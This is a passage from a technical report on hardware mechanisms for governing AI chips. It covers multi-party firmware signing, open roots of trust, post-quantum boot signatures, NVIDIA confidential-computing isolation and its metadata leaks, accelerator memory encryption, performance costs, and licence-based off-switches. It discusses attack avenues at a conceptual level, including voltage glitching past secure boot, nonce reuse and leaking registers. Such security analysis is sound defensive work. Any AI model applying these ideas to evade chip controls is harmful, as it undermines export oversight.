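Petrie and Aarne propose that a guarantee processor accept an update only when enough named stakeholders have authorised it. In the simplest form, a *k*-of-*n* rule, the chip stores *n* public keys and runs a new firmware image only if that exact image has valid signatures under at least *k* of them.

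With a 3-of-5 rule, an attacker has to obtain three keys. If each key independently has a 5% chance of being stolen during the chip's life, the chance that three or more are stolen is about 0.12%. Updates can also continue after two signers lose their keys. These figures are optimistic if all five signers keep their keys in the same product, or if one government can pressure several of them.

The value of *k* also determines who can block an update. Suppose two rival states hold two keys each and a neutral body holds the fifth. Under a 3-of-5 rule, one state and the neutral body can approve firmware over the other state's objection. Under a 4-of-5 rule, every update needs at least one signature from each state, which is probably what both would want in a treaty. But either state could delay an urgent repair by withholding both its signatures, leaving every chip vulnerable.

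Petrie and Aarne suggest that different kinds of update could need approval from different stakeholders. For instance, a repair that leaves the rules unchanged might need three signatures, and a change to the rules four. Signers would have to examine each repair closely, because it could hide a harmful change. Petrie and Aarne also allow updates to the approval rule itself. These should need at least as many signatures as any other change, or an attacker could start by lowering the number of signatures required.

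A manufacturer could get some of this benefit on existing chips by dividing its signing key among several holders, who would produce an ordinary signature together. But outsiders would have to trust that the manufacturer had not kept a complete copy of the key.

Caliptra's CHIPS Alliance specification already includes a two-party version of joint approval. The manufacturer's signature shows that the firmware is genuine, and the owner's shows that the owner has authorised the update. This protects a cloud company from changes it did not ask for. An authoriser that distrusts both the manufacturer and the owner would still need the rule to include its own key.

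### Closed and open roots of trust

NVIDIA publishes overviews of its security design, the source code of its kernel driver and tools for checking attestation reports. The firmware on its security processors is closed, so customers can confirm that a chip runs the version NVIDIA signed but cannot read the code to see what it does. Two open projects offer an alternative.

OpenTitan is a design for a complete security chip. Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026) announced that the first chip built to the design, made by Nuvoton, was shipping in Chromebooks. The project publishes the hardware design, documentation and tests, and runs more than 40,000 tests every night. *OpenTitan Silicon Evaluation*, by the German research institute Fraunhofer AISEC, describes tests on production chips that included side-channel attacks. A chip's owner can take control of its update schedule, so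 that the manufacturer no longer has to co-sign each release. This is attractive to a cloud company, but it is the wrong arrangement when the chip is meant to restrict its owner.

Caliptra is a block of circuitry that goes inside a larger chip such as a CPU or GPU. Microsoft, AMD, Google and NVIDIA established it in 2022. *Caliptra 2.1*, a Microsoft blog post (Bryankel, 2025), reports that the complete subsystem has 1,640,145 logic gates, about 62% of them for cryptography and key storage. The project publishes its hardware design, firmware, test benches and validation results. Outside firms have also reviewed it, including NCC Group (2023), which worked from the public code.

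According to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025), the early version of Caliptra handled identity and measurement, and version 2.0 added secure boot controlled by the manufacturer. A chip maker that says it uses Caliptra should therefore specify the version. The four founding companies decide major technical questions by a three-quarters vote. Anyone can inspect the design, but a state that distrusts American companies would have no vote on changes to it.

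It is harder to establish which accelerators contain either design. SemiAnalysis' *Caliptra*, written soon after the project began, predicted that Microsoft and Google would require it in the processors, network chips and storage controllers they buy for their data centres. Engineers from AMD, Google, Intel, Marvell, Microsoft and NVIDIA were listed on the programme for the October 2026 conference sessions related to Caliptra, but a company can contribute to the project without using it in a particular product. AMD's description of its 2026 accelerator, the MI455X, includes a "silicon root of trust" and the protocol it supports, but not which design it uses.

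OpenTitan's clearest link to large processors is through the chip company Rivos. In October 2025, according to OpenTitan's project timeline, Rivos announced that it had securely provisioned a root of trust based on Darjeeling, the OpenTitan design for use inside a larger chip. Google expected to deploy the standalone OpenTitan chip in its data centres later in 2026. Google's older Titan chips can already accompany an accelerator, according to Google Cloud's *Titan hardware chip*, but Titan is Google's own design.

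| | NVIDIA H100 | OpenTitan | Caliptra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Processors inside the GPU, sometimes with an external controller | Separate chip, or a block inside a larger one | Block inside a larger chip |
| What outsiders can read | Overviews, driver code, verification tools | Hardware design, documentation, tests | Hardware design, firmware, validation results |
| Who approves firmware | NVIDIA | Manufacturer for the first stage, owner for later ones | Manufacturer and owner |
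| Signatures at boot | RSA in the documented check of GSP firmware | ECDSA with SLH-DSA | ECC with LMS or ML-DSA |
| Accelerators in 2026 | H100 | Rivos has announced a related root of trust | Use in particular accelerators is hard to confirm |

An open root of trust is a modest improvement for a hospital renting GPUs, since the hospital already trusts the manufacturer with the rest of the chip. It would matter much more under a treaty, where either side might refuse closed firmware from the other. Both sides would still need random teardowns to check the finished chips.

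### Signatures for a chip that lasts

A chip that enters service at the end of 2026 may still be running in 2031 or later. The manufacturer can update most of its firmware, but not the boot ROM. If attackers learn to forge the signatures that the ROM accepts, they can load their own firmware on every chip of that type, and no update can fix the ROM's signature check.

A sufficiently large quantum computer could break both RSA and elliptic-curve signatures such as ECDSA. The documented check of GSP firmware on H100 and Blackwell uses RSA. The main replacements are ML-DSA, which relies on the difficulty of problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), and SLH-DSA and LMS, which rely only on hash functions.

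NIST, the US standards agency, approved LMS in 2020 and published standards for ML-DSA and SLH-DSA in August 2024. It intends SLH-DSA as a backup in case ML-DSA proves vulnerable. SLH-DSA doesn't rely on the lattice problems that ML-DSA is based on, so an attack on those problems need not affect it.

US agencies, including NIST, have advised organisations to start preparing for the change early. Hash-based signatures are already available, so doubts about lattice schemes would be a poor reason to build another generation of boot ROMs that support only RSA.

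Hash-based signatures are the more cautious choice for a firmware signature check that can't be replaced. Every common signature scheme already hashes the firmware before signing it, so a scheme built entirely from hash functions adds few new ways to fail. The main drawback is size. An SLH-DSA signature is at least 7,856 bytes, compared with 64 for ECDSA on a common 256-bit curve, but that is small next to the firmware. LMS signatures are shorter, but the signer has to keep an exact record of which one-time keys it has used, because reusing one can allow forgery.

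A designer can also require two signatures of different kinds. OpenTitan's *Mask ROM Signature Verification Module* specifies both ECDSA and SLH-DSA for its first chip. If the chip requires both signatures, an attacker has to break both schemes to forge an update. Caliptra's fuses provide for an elliptic-curve key with either an LMS or an ML-DSA key. If the manufacturer can manage the one-time keys reliably, LMS looks safer than ML-DSA for boot because it relies only on hash functions.

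Attestation has different needs because the chip itself has to sign reports frequently. Five SLH-DSA signatures in a certificate chain would take up at least 39 kilobytes, and signing every report would be slow on a small security processor. ML-DSA is more practical. Caliptra 2.1 includes circuits for it, and Google plans to support it for both boot and attestation in the second OpenTitan chip. Attestation keys and certificates are also easier to replace than a boot ROM, if the designer has planned for it. Microsoft engineers were due to present a replacement method for Caliptra at the October conference. With this method, a chip generates a new certificate chain from its internal secrets without exposing them.

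## Keeping the operator and other tenants out of a running job

A tenant can start sending data once it has checked the attestation report and marked the GPU as ready. But the operator still runs the host, and on an ordinary GPU a host administrator can read the chip's memory and change its settings. Confidential mode has to block that access while still letting the operator manage the machine.

### The protected region and its firewall

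In confidential mode, an H100 divides its HBM into a large Compute Protected Region, which holds the tenant's code and data, and a small unprotected remainder. A firewall stops the host from reaching the protected region over PCIe, and other GPUs can't reach it over NVLink. Once a compute core has used protected memory, any attempt to access memory outside the region causes a fault, so a malicious program on the GPU can't simply write the tenant's data where the operator can read it.

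Most data enters and leaves the protected region through copy engines, circuits that move data between memories. They encrypt whatever they take out, and decrypt and check whatever they bring in. The GPU System Processor (GSP) has its own encryption hardware and handles smaller transfers for the driver. SEC2 can decrypt data but can't encrypt it, so some of its signals to the driver are unprotected.

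The host also controls a GPU through registers, small storage locations that hold settings and status information. It reaches them through a 16-megabyte address range called BAR0. Confidential mode turns on a filter that hides most of this range. NVIDIA doesn't publish what each register does, so Gu and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University tested the filter from the host's side. Their program read the whole range on an H100 in four-byte steps, about 4.2 million positions, with confidential mode off and then on.

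| Result of the reading | Confidential mode off | Confidential mode on |
|---|---|---|
| Non-zero value | 7.94% | 0.02% (1,042 positions) |
| Zero | 11.81% | 99.78% |
| Error | 80.25% | 0.19% |

The filter works on a large scale. It also returns zeros where the GPU used to return errors, so an attacker can't tell a hidden register from one that doesn't exist.

The remaining 1,042 positions are harder to judge. The operator needs some of them to manage the GPU, but at least one exposes information about the tenant's job, because it holds a pointer that advances whenever the GPU logs a memory fault. The scan only read the registers, so it doesn't show which ones the host could also change. A single register that let the host weaken the firewall would be more serious than a thousand that expose only harmless status readings. Gu and colleagues asked NVIDIA to explain what the exposed registers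 do and why management software needs them.

### Following one block of data

Before any data moves, the driver in the confidential virtual machine and the GSP establish a shared secret through a handshake. They derive 44 keys from it: six for the GSP, six for SEC2 and 32 for the copy engines. Each of the eight copy engines has four keys because it uses separate keys for incoming and outgoing data, and for the application and the operating system's drivers. An attacker who obtained one key could read only the traffic encrypted under it, unlike an attacker with the shared secret, who could derive every key.

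Suppose the tenant is loading a model's weights, and the next block is about half a megabyte. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports blocks of roughly this size on a B200, a Blackwell GPU.

The block starts in the virtual machine's private memory, which the GPU can't read. Software in the virtual machine encrypts it with the copy engine's incoming key and the current counter value, producing an encrypted block and a tag. It puts both in the staging buffer, where the operator can see them, and gives the copy engine their location. The copy engine fetches the block over PCIe and checks the tag against its own counter. If the tag matches, the copy engine writes the decrypted block to the protected region, and both sides advance their counters. Results return the same way, encrypted with the outgoing key.

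The tag and the counter expose any block that the operator alters or replays. The operator can still delete blocks and stall the job, and can see how much data moves and when.

Weights and patient records pass through CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running programs on its GPUs, and much of CUDA is closed-source. Gu and colleagues intercepted CUDA's calls to an encryption library and saw requests for the copy engines' keys. They could not follow the data itself, so they inferred this part of its route from what the hardware allows.

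### What the host can still learn

Gu and colleagues identified six paths between the virtual machine and an H100. They examined each one by adding monitoring code to NVIDIA's open drivers and reading the shared memory as a hostile host would.

| Path | What confidential mode protects | What the host can still see or change |
|---|---|---|
| Driver's calls to the GSP | Contents of commands and replies | Queue positions, message headers and the buffer's address table |
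| Memory transfers through the GSP | Contents | Time taken, which hints at the size |
| Reports of memory faults | Contents | The pointer that advances with each fault |
| Unified memory, which gives the CPU and GPU one set of addresses | Most commands and queues | SEC2's queue positions and completion signals |
| Wiping of freed memory | Commands carry signatures | The commands themselves, and the completion signals |
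| CUDA | Probably the tenant's data and programs | Unknown |

The driver's calls to the GSP, which it uses to manage the GPU, revealed the most. The contents of each call were encrypted, but the metadata was in plaintext. The team extracted the codes for 1,588 command types to help interpret the traffic. For calls that took up more than one slot in the queue, the length alone could reveal the type of command with high accuracy. Someone who controls the host could therefore follow much of the driver's activity without breaking any encryption.

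The host could also change the markers that show which call to read next, which might make the GPU skip, repeat or reorder calls. Gu and colleagues describe this as a partial loss of integrity, but they did not demonstrate an attack that changed a job's results.

The researchers timed 4,394 memory transfers through the GSP over the life of one virtual machine. Transfers of 8 to 256 bytes took about the same time, but transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer, so an observer could tell large transfers from small ones. This is a minor leak on its own, since the tenant's bulk data probably takes another route. Making every call take the same time or adding random delays would fix it, but would slow the driver down a little.

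SEC2 can't encrypt, so its completion signals are unprotected. When the driver frees memory, SEC2 wipes it and then signals that it has finished. The host can't forge the signed wipe command, but it can tamper with the completion signal, and in principle the driver might then reuse memory that still holds old data. The danger to the next tenant is smaller, because SEC2 can also reset the GPU, which deletes the session keys and wipes the memory before the host can read it.

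None of these leaks exposed a model's weights or a tenant's records. The main uncertainty is CUDA, because outsiders can't examine the path that carries the most valuable data. A hospital could probably accept the metadata leaks, but a developer with very valuable weights has good reason to ask NVIDIA for an independent review of the closed software.

Gu and colleagues reported their findings to NVIDIA's product security team, but their paper doesn't mention a reply. It does note an improvement in newer drivers, which have two separate keys for wiping memory instead of reusing a key from another task. One of the new keys is for encryption and was still unused, so NVIDIA may be planning to encrypt the wiping commands as well.

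### What Blackwell and Rubin add

NVIDIA left NVLink unencrypted on the H100 for speed. Blackwell's NVLink encryption reached customers in stages. In August 2025, NVIDIA's release notes (2025) listed confidential mode on the B200 only for single-GPU virtual machines. By June 2026, Asad and Grunseid were running models across eight B200s with NVLink encryption on. Rubin extends the protected group to a rack of 72 GPUs.

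Jobs that span separate machines are still harder to run in confidential mode. A network card normally exchanges data directly with GPU memory, but the B200 blocks this in confidential mode, so the data has to go through the CPU at each end and be encrypted and decrypted along the way. This is a problem for large inference services that process prompts on one group of machines and generate answers on another, because they move a lot of intermediate data between the two. Asad and Grunseid did not measure the overhead.

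A planned change would remove the staging buffer. Under the TDISP standard, the virtual machine checks a device's identity and firmware, then lets it read private memory directly, while hardware at both ends encrypts the PCIe link. Intel and AMD each have their own version of the CPU support. According to Gu and colleagues, NVIDIA's version 590 driver still used staging buffers on both Hopper and Blackwell, and the first parts of the Linux support arrived in February 2026. In June, the B200 system that Asad and Grunseid tested still lacked the necessary hardware and driver support.

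Direct access should be faster, and it would make a programmer less likely to forget to encrypt something. It also requires more trust in the GPU. With a staging buffer, a compromised GPU can read only what the virtual machine sends it, but direct access could let it read or alter private memory. A flaw in the GPU's firmware could then expose everything in the virtual machine.

It remains unclear whether any of these chips encrypts HBM. *Confidential LLM Inference* says that data stays encrypted in Blackwell's memory. Asad and Grunseid say the same, but their detailed list of what confidential mode encrypts on the B200 contains only PCIe copies, the command channel and NVLink. VentureBeat wrote that Rubin racks encrypt every bus, which may or may not include the connection between a GPU and its HBM.

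Performance tests don't show whether HBM is encrypted. Asad and Grunseid found that confidential mode left HBM's performance unchanged, but that could mean either that the memory has no encryption or that the encryption circuits are fast enough to hide the delay. A buyer should assume that HBM holds plaintext unless NVIDIA confirms otherwise in writing for the particular chip. This matters most to buyers worried about attackers with laboratory equipment, since the firewall already keeps the host's software out.

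### Separating jobs inside one accelerator

Giving each tenant a whole accelerator can leave much of it idle. *sNPU* (Feng, Feng et al., 2024) found that most of the AI jobs it examined used less than half the computing capacity of a core in Google's TPU. Its design lets a confidential job and an ordinary job share a neural processing unit (NPU), the kind of accelerator found in a phone's main chip.

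Encrypting external memory isn't enough when two jobs share a chip, because both use the accelerator's internal memory, where data is in plaintext. On chips from Apple, AMD, Qualcomm and Imagination, a flaw called LeftoverLocals let one program read what another had left in local memory. A demonstration used it to listen in on another user's chatbot session.

The sNPU design adds a tag, usually a single bit, to each line of this internal memory to mark it as secure or ordinary. Each core also has its own tag, which only trusted software can change. In memory that belongs to one core, the core can't read a line whose tag differs from its own. It can overwrite the line, but this destroys the old contents and changes the line's tag. In memory that several cores share, an ordinary core can neither read nor write a secure line. The driver can still place data anywhere, because the hardware checks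 every access.

Messages between cores also carry a tag, and a core rejects any message with the wrong tag. Trusted software also checks that a job has received the requested arrangement of cores. Otherwise, a compromised driver could place an attacker's core between the job's cores and intercept its intermediate results.

Feng and colleagues tested the design in a hardware simulation with six fairly small models. The design caused no measurable slowdown, whereas wiping the internal memory at every job switch slowed some models by about 25%. It needed about 1% more memory circuitry. The trusted software had 12,854 lines of code, compared with 631,063 for one NPU driver, so an auditor would have far less to read.

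The design suits a phone better than a cloud server. It has two hardware categories, and two tenants who distrust each other would both belong in the secure one. Separating them takes more tag bits or extra software checks. The threat model also excludes side channels, which are a greater concern when such tenants share a chip.

### Encrypting memory at low cost

Designs for encrypting external memory have to keep up with the accelerator. They usually combine each piece of data with a pad, a string of random-looking bits that AES, the standard encryption algorithm, generates from a secret key:

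*c* = *p* ⊕ AES(*K*, *a* ‖ *v*)

Here *p* is the plaintext, *c* the ciphertext, *K* the key, *a* the memory address and *v* a version number that increases with every write. The symbol ‖ joins two values end to end, and ⊕ is exclusive or (XOR), which flips a bit of the data wherever the pad has a 1. Applying the same pad again restores the plaintext. The chip can calculate the pad while it waits for the data to arrive, which hides much of the delay.

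Detecting changes adds more overhead. An eight-byte tag for every 64 bytes of data adds 12.5% to memory traffic. To stop an attacker from replaying old data, the chip also has to track version numbers, which CPU designs protect with a tree of further checks. *SeDA*, by Xuan, Wang and colleagues, simulated such a scheme on a model of Google's first TPU and found that traffic rose by 30% and jobs ran 22% slower.

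Neural networks use memory in a predictable order, so an accelerator can work out the version numbers without storing them outside the chip. SeDA also uses XOR to combine all the tags for one layer of the network into a single tag, small enough to keep on the chip. XOR gives the same result in any order, so SeDA includes each block's position in its own tag. Otherwise, an attacker could swap two blocks without changing the combined tag. In the simulation, traffic rose by 0.12% and the slowdown was below 1%. However, the chip finishes checking a layer only after reading all of it, so it may calculate with altered data before detecting the change.

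Xuan, Xuan and colleagues (2026), largely the same group, choose block sizes more carefully in a follow-up, *Towards Secure and Efficient DNN Accelerators via Hardware-Software Co-Design*. They report less than 1.6% extra energy for memory access, compared with about 30% for the CPU-style scheme.

Both designs also save circuitry by running AES once for a large block and deriving several pads from the result. They XOR the shared pad *s* with different round keys, which are values that AES calculates from its main key. This shortcut looks unsafe. For two pieces of the same block, combining the ciphertexts cancels the shared pad:

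*c*₁ ⊕ *c*₂ = *p*₁ ⊕ *p*₂ ⊕ *k*₁ ⊕ *k*₂

If an attacker correctly guesses that both pieces contain only zeros, which are common in neural networks, the result is *k*₁ ⊕ *k*₂. With 128-bit AES and two neighbouring round keys, that is enough to calculate the main key. Xuan and colleagues argue that each pad looks random, but pads that look random individually can still be related. The reduction in memory traffic doesn't depend on the shortcut, so a designer could keep the combined tags and use more AES circuits instead.

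These results are also for a simulated TPU with far less memory bandwidth than a data-centre GPU. It had 20 gigabytes per second, while Rubin's HBM has up to 22 terabytes per second, about 1,100 times as much. The 2026 paper lists a fast AES circuit that uses 165 picojoules for each 16 bytes. At that rate, encrypting all of Rubin's memory traffic would take about 230 watts. A modern manufacturing process would reduce this considerably, but the figure helps to explain why a vendor might rely on the sealed package instead.

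### The cost in speed

Asad and Grunseid measured how much NVIDIA's confidential mode reduces performance by running each job with and without protection on the same machine with eight B200s. Both work for Confidential.ai, a company that presumably benefits if customers think confidential computing has little effect on performance. Their summary emphasises the best results, but they also publish the poor ones and describe their methods in detail. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* similarly puts confidential performance at 98% of normal, but NVIDIA has an even larger interest in the result.

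| Job | Cost of confidential mode |
|---|---|
| Inference on one GPU, unmodified serving software | 34–39% less output |
| Inference on one GPU, modified software | Usually about 1% or less; 6.5% in the worst case |
| Inference on four GPUs, answers of 2,048 tokens | 1.5% less output |
| Inference on eight GPUs, answers of 2,048 tokens | About 3% less output |
| Inference on eight GPUs, answers of 256 tokens | 14% less output |
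| Training on eight GPUs, 16-bit numbers | 13% more time |
| Training on eight GPUs, mixture-of-experts model | 11% more time |
| Training on eight GPUs, 8-bit numbers | 24% more time |

A service that needs 1,000 GPUs without protection would need about 31 more if protection reduced throughput by 3%, and about 640 more if it reduced throughput by 39%. The choice of configuration therefore matters much more than the hardware's minimum overhead.

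The 39% loss came from a small delay at every step. A language model produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time for each request, and the GPU has to send that token back to the CPU. The serving software normally copies it while the GPU works on the next step. In confidential mode the copy held up the next step, and the share of time the GPU was busy fell from 74% to 57%. Moving the copy to a separate worker thread removed nearly all the loss. In June 2026 this change was not yet standard in the main serving programs, so a customer who installed one without modification could expect the larger loss.

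The other main slowdown on a single GPU comes from starting work. The CPU submits a long series of small programs to the GPU, and in confidential mode each submission goes through the encrypted command channel. One submission took 15.7 microseconds in confidential mode and 3.45 microseconds without it.

Asad and Grunseid tested this with a simple imitation of a language model that needed about 181 submissions per step. At 12 microseconds per submission, confidential mode should have added 2.2 milliseconds to each step, but it added 3.7, raising the total from 2.64 to 6.36 milliseconds. They don't explain the other 1.5 milliseconds.

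In another test, they recorded the whole step as a CUDA graph, which the CPU can start with a single submission, and confidential mode then added only 0.09 milliseconds. The calculations were the same, so nearly all of the time confidential mode adds without the graph must come from submitting the programs one by one.

Some of the extra time probably comes from lost overlap between the CPU and GPU. Without protection, 181 submissions take about 0.62 milliseconds, but they made the step only 0.14 milliseconds longer than in the graph version because the CPU could prepare later programs while the GPU ran earlier ones. If confidential mode prevents this overlap, the step would take roughly 0.5 milliseconds longer. The remaining millisecond or so would make sense if each submission took about 17 extra microseconds instead of 12. Asad and Grunseid call 12 a minimum, and they measured about 31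 microseconds per submission when all eight GPUs were in confidential mode. This explanation fits the measurements, but confirming it would require timing the submissions in the same test.

In a test with real serving software, confidential mode added 2.28 milliseconds per step, which the paper attributes to about 185 submissions. The paper presents this as confirmation that its formula predicts the delay almost exactly, but that claim is weakened because the same formula missed about 40% of the delay in the paper's own simplified test. The advice to record the work as a graph still holds, because doing so avoids most of the delay however long each submission takes.

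Software changes can't remove the slowdown from encrypting NVLink. When a model spans several GPUs, the GPUs must repeatedly combine their partial results. Asad and Grunseid report that encryption slows these operations by about 10%, although their bandwidths for one common operation, 185 gigabytes per second without encryption and 156 with it, imply 16%. Encryption slows small messages more. A short write to another GPU took 14.5 microseconds instead of 3.7.

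The effect on a job depends on the share of its time spent on this communication. GPUs exchange a lot of data while reading a prompt and much less while generating the answer. A longer answer makes prompt reading a smaller share of the job, which is why the loss fell from 14% for 256-token answers to 1–3% for 2,048-token answers. The headline figure of 1–3% is therefore a poor guide for a hospital that feeds in patient records and asks for short summaries or billing codes.

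Using fewer GPUs can also reduce the performance loss. One large model lost half as much performance on four GPUs as on eight, while still producing 94% as much output. Such reductions are harder in training because the GPUs exchange data throughout. Asad and Grunseid summarise the training overhead as 10–13%, but this leaves out their 8-bit test, where each step took 24% longer.

Loading a model is also much slower. One CPU core does the encryption for each GPU, and adding threads didn't help. Transfers to the GPU ran at 3.5 to 10 gigabytes per second in different tests, compared with 51.6 without protection. Loading 140 gigabytes of weights through one such connection would take 14 to 40 seconds instead of about three. The delay matters mainly for services that switch models often. NVIDIA recommends a recent version of the OpenSSL encryption library, which makes better use of the CPU.

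Finding the cause of a slowdown is harder in confidential mode. According to NVIDIA's operations guide, the firewalls block developer tools such as the Nsight profiler. Confidential mode also restricts precise GPU timers, because they could help an attacker infer what a job is doing. Asad and Grunseid had to rely on overall throughput and a less precise clock. One of their early tests showed a 16% loss that turned out to be 2% after they restarted the machine. A buyer should measure its own workload with confidential mode on and off, after a clean restart each time, before deciding how many GPUs to rent.

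## Making a chip stop without a valid licence

Confidential mode limits what an operator can read, but the operator can still run any job on its own chips. A government that approves an export and later finds the chips with a different buyer needs a way to make them stop working. The usual proposal is a licence that the chip must keep renewing. Nobody has built such a scheme, including the most detailed one proposed, Petrie's embedded off-switch.

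### The licence loop

In Petrie's design, licensing is a loop:

1. The chip generates a nonce, and the owner passes it to the authoriser.
2. If the authoriser approves, it signs a licence for that nonce and sends it back.
3. The chip checks the signature and the nonce. If both are correct, it adds a set amount to its usage allowance.
4. Each operation reduces the allowance by one.
5. When the allowance reaches zero, the chip halts until it receives another licence.

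An old licence doesn't work because the chip now requires a signature on a different number. Restarting the chip doesn't help either, because its allowance is zero each time it powers on.

An "off" signal can't reach a smuggled chip that its holder keeps offline and shielded. If the chip instead needs regular licence renewals to keep running, cutting it off makes it halt when its current licence expires. Engineers call this a deadman's switch, after the handle that a train driver has to keep holding. The drawback is that the chip can't distinguish a smuggler from an honest owner whose connection has failed, so it halts for both.

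The authoriser can also attach conditions to renewal. For example, *The Closing Window* (2026) proposes that new chips should function only if they prove their location.

A chip need not stop completely when its licence expires. O'Gara and colleagues allow for a chip that keeps running at reduced capacity, and *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) argues that a complete shutdown is too drastic because it disrupts other work on the same system. Reduced capacity would let a hospital keep a small service going. It would be less effective against smuggling, since 10,000 chips at a tenth of their speed can do about as much as 1,000 at full speed.

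### One check in existing firmware

The quickest way to introduce licences would be a firmware update. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes a minimal version. The licence is a small file that names one chip and gives a licence number and an allowance in clock cycles. The paper's example grants 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last about a week at 1.7 gigahertz. The firmware checks the chip's identity and the licence's signature, and accepts only a licence number higher than any it has used before. It then records the number and starts counting down the cycles.

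Clock cycles measure how long a chip has been running, so they only roughly indicate how much work it has done. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes counting arithmetic operations instead, which suits a rule about the size of training runs. Counting cycles is enough for switching a chip on or off, and every AI chip can do it.

Petrie thought a proof of concept would take about three months and a more robust version six, with deployment possible within a year. NVIDIA's public documentation suggested that the H100 already had the required features, including secure boot and rollback protection. The documentation did not say how much secure memory was free for recording used licences.

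One check protects the whole chip, which is a weakness. Petrie and Aarne note that an attacker with physical access can sometimes make a chip accept unsigned firmware by disturbing its voltage during secure boot. That firmware could leave out the licence check.

### Thousands of checks in the silicon

Petrie's 2025 design spreads the licence check across thousands of small circuits, called security blocks. Each block generates its own nonce, verifies its own licence and keeps its own allowance. It also does a simple job that the chip needs, such as adding numbers or sending data left or right depending on the first bit of the data's address. When a block's allowance runs out, it stops doing that job and the chip's calculations go wrong.

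The blocks take up little space. Petrie cites a compact circuit for checking ECDSA signatures that needs about 9,000 logic gates. At four transistors per gate, that is 36,000 transistors, or roughly 40,000 with the rest of the block. Ten thousand blocks would need 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. Fitting them in could be a bigger problem than the space they use, and Petrie concedes that they could complicate the chip's physical layout.

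| | Firmware check | Security blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Location | One control processor | Thousands of circuits across the chip |
| Suitable chips | Possibly existing ones, including the H100 | New designs only |
| Defence against reused licences | Record of used numbers, or a fresh request | Fresh nonce for every licence |
| Authoriser's public key | In the firmware, so an update can replace it | Wired into the circuit permanently |
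| What a physical attacker must defeat | One check | Most of the blocks, without damaging the chip |

Even a reliable attack would rarely succeed against every block when there are thousands. If each attempt has a 99% chance of success and the attacker needs 5,000 successes, the chance that all of them work is 0.99⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 1.5 × 10⁻²².

The most questionable assumption in that calculation is that the blocks fail independently. Ten thousand copies of one circuit have the same design errors, so a mistake in the signature check could open all of them at once. Petrie therefore recommends putting several different designs on each chip.

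Attackers may also be content with part of a chip. Manufacturers already sell accelerators with faulty cores switched off, so someone who unlocked half the cores might have an accelerator that works at half capacity. The blocks should therefore control circuits that the whole chip relies on. Petrie also wants auditors to confirm from the finished layout that every path for data or computation passes through several blocks.

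Ansari criticises the security blocks for being exposed across the chip's surface, with no single sealed boundary. A guarantee processor in its own enclosure is easier to protect but creates a single point of failure. Adapting the performance counters in existing chips would be the cheapest option but also the weakest, because firmware can access them. Ansari prefers adapted counters for domestic rules in the near term, where operators cooperate, and the enclosed processor where the stakes are higher. A manufacturer could also combine two of these approaches by putting a chip with security blocks inside a sealed enclosure.

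Any design in silicon would take years to have much effect. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding guarantee hardware to the leading accelerator designs would take one to four years, and that older chips would remain useful for frontier development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. If manufacturers began at the end of 2026, the older chips would stop being useful for that purpose between mid-2030 and late 2034. Security blocks would probably take a similar time.

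### Nonces and keys

The simplest nonce is a random number. Petrie uses 128 bits and calculates the chance that a new nonce matches one the authoriser has already signed. With 10,000 blocks on each of a million chips, two licences per block per day and five years of use, there would be about 36 trillion old licences. Dividing by 2¹²⁸ gives a chance of about 1 in 10²⁵. Petrie's footnote gives 1,000 blocks per chip, but the total of 36 trillion fits 10,000, and the chance is negligible in either case.

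A faulty random number generator is a more realistic danger. If an attacker could fix all but 20 of the 128 bits, only about a million nonces would be possible, and the blocks on one chip would use that many licences in under two months. The attacker could then reuse old licences. Petrie proposes combining several sources of randomness, so that the attacker has to interfere with all of them.

A random nonce doesn't identify the chip that produced it. Unless each request comes with an attestation report, an approved company could submit nonces from smuggled chips in place of its own.

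The alternative is a stored counter. Each block forms its nonce from a permanent identity number and the number of licences it has used, so it never repeats a nonce and needs no randomness. Daily licences for five years would take about 2,000 antifuses, which are memory bits that a high voltage sets permanently. But that voltage comes from outside the block, and an attacker who cut it off might stop the counter from advancing and reuse a licence.

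The firmware version has a similar problem with its record of used licences. If the record is kept in ordinary flash memory, an owner could restore an earlier copy. Petrie suggests using spare fuses instead, but a chip may have only tens or hundreds. With 100 fuses, each licence would have to last about 18 days for the chip to run for five years. If the chip has no spare secure memory, the firmware can send a fresh random request each time, as the security blocks do.

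A chip can recognise a genuine licence by checking a public-key signature. It holds only the authoriser's public key, so an attacker has no secret to extract from it. Petrie would wire that key into the circuit so that nobody can configure it wrongly, but the key then can't be replaced if a thief obtains the matching private key. ECDSA signatures are also vulnerable to quantum computers.

A block could instead share a secret AES key with the authoriser. The authoriser encrypts the nonce, and the block does the same and checks that the results match. Quantum computers threaten AES much less than ECDSA, but the authoriser has to store every block's key. For a million chips with 10,000 blocks each, that is ten billion keys, or 320 gigabytes of secrets that could be stolen. Petrie gives the AES circuit's area as 20 square micrometres in an older manufacturing process. That would hold only a few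 dozen gates, so the figure looks like a misprint. A realistic circuit needs thousands of gates, which should still be practical, since the ECDSA check needs thousands too.

Petrie's last variant avoids cryptographic algorithms in case someone finds a flaw in them. The block and the authoriser share 10,000 random bits. Each nonce selects 50 of them, and their values form the licence. After 100 licences, an eavesdropper would know at most half of the shared bits. Petrie reasons that the attacker must then guess about 25 bits, which takes around 2²⁵ attempts, or a year at one per second.

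This estimate looks too optimistic if each wrong guess produces a new nonce, because some nonces select mostly known bits. When half the secret is known, the attacker gets each bit right with probability 3/4, because the old licences reveal it half the time and a random guess is right in half of the remaining cases. The chance of getting all 50 right is (3/4)⁵⁰, or about 1 in 1.8 million, so the attack would take three weeks on average. Doubling the secret to 20,000 bits lowers the probability for each bit to 5/8 and raises the average to about 500 years. The scheme can therefore still work, but it needs more memory than Petrie allows.

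### How long a licence should last

Once the authoriser stops signing licences, a chip can still use its remaining allowance and any unused licences its owner has saved. If *A* operations remain in the allowance and the owner has *u* unused licences worth *L* operations each, the chip can do *A* + *uL* more operations before it halts. Issuing licences worth fewer operations keeps this total small.

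They also require the authoriser to sign many licences. Issuing two a day for every block on a million chips would take 20 billion signatures a day, or about 230,000 per second. Keys that sign continuously must stay connected to working computers, where they are easier to steal than keys in a vault. Monthly licences would require about 3,900 signatures per second.

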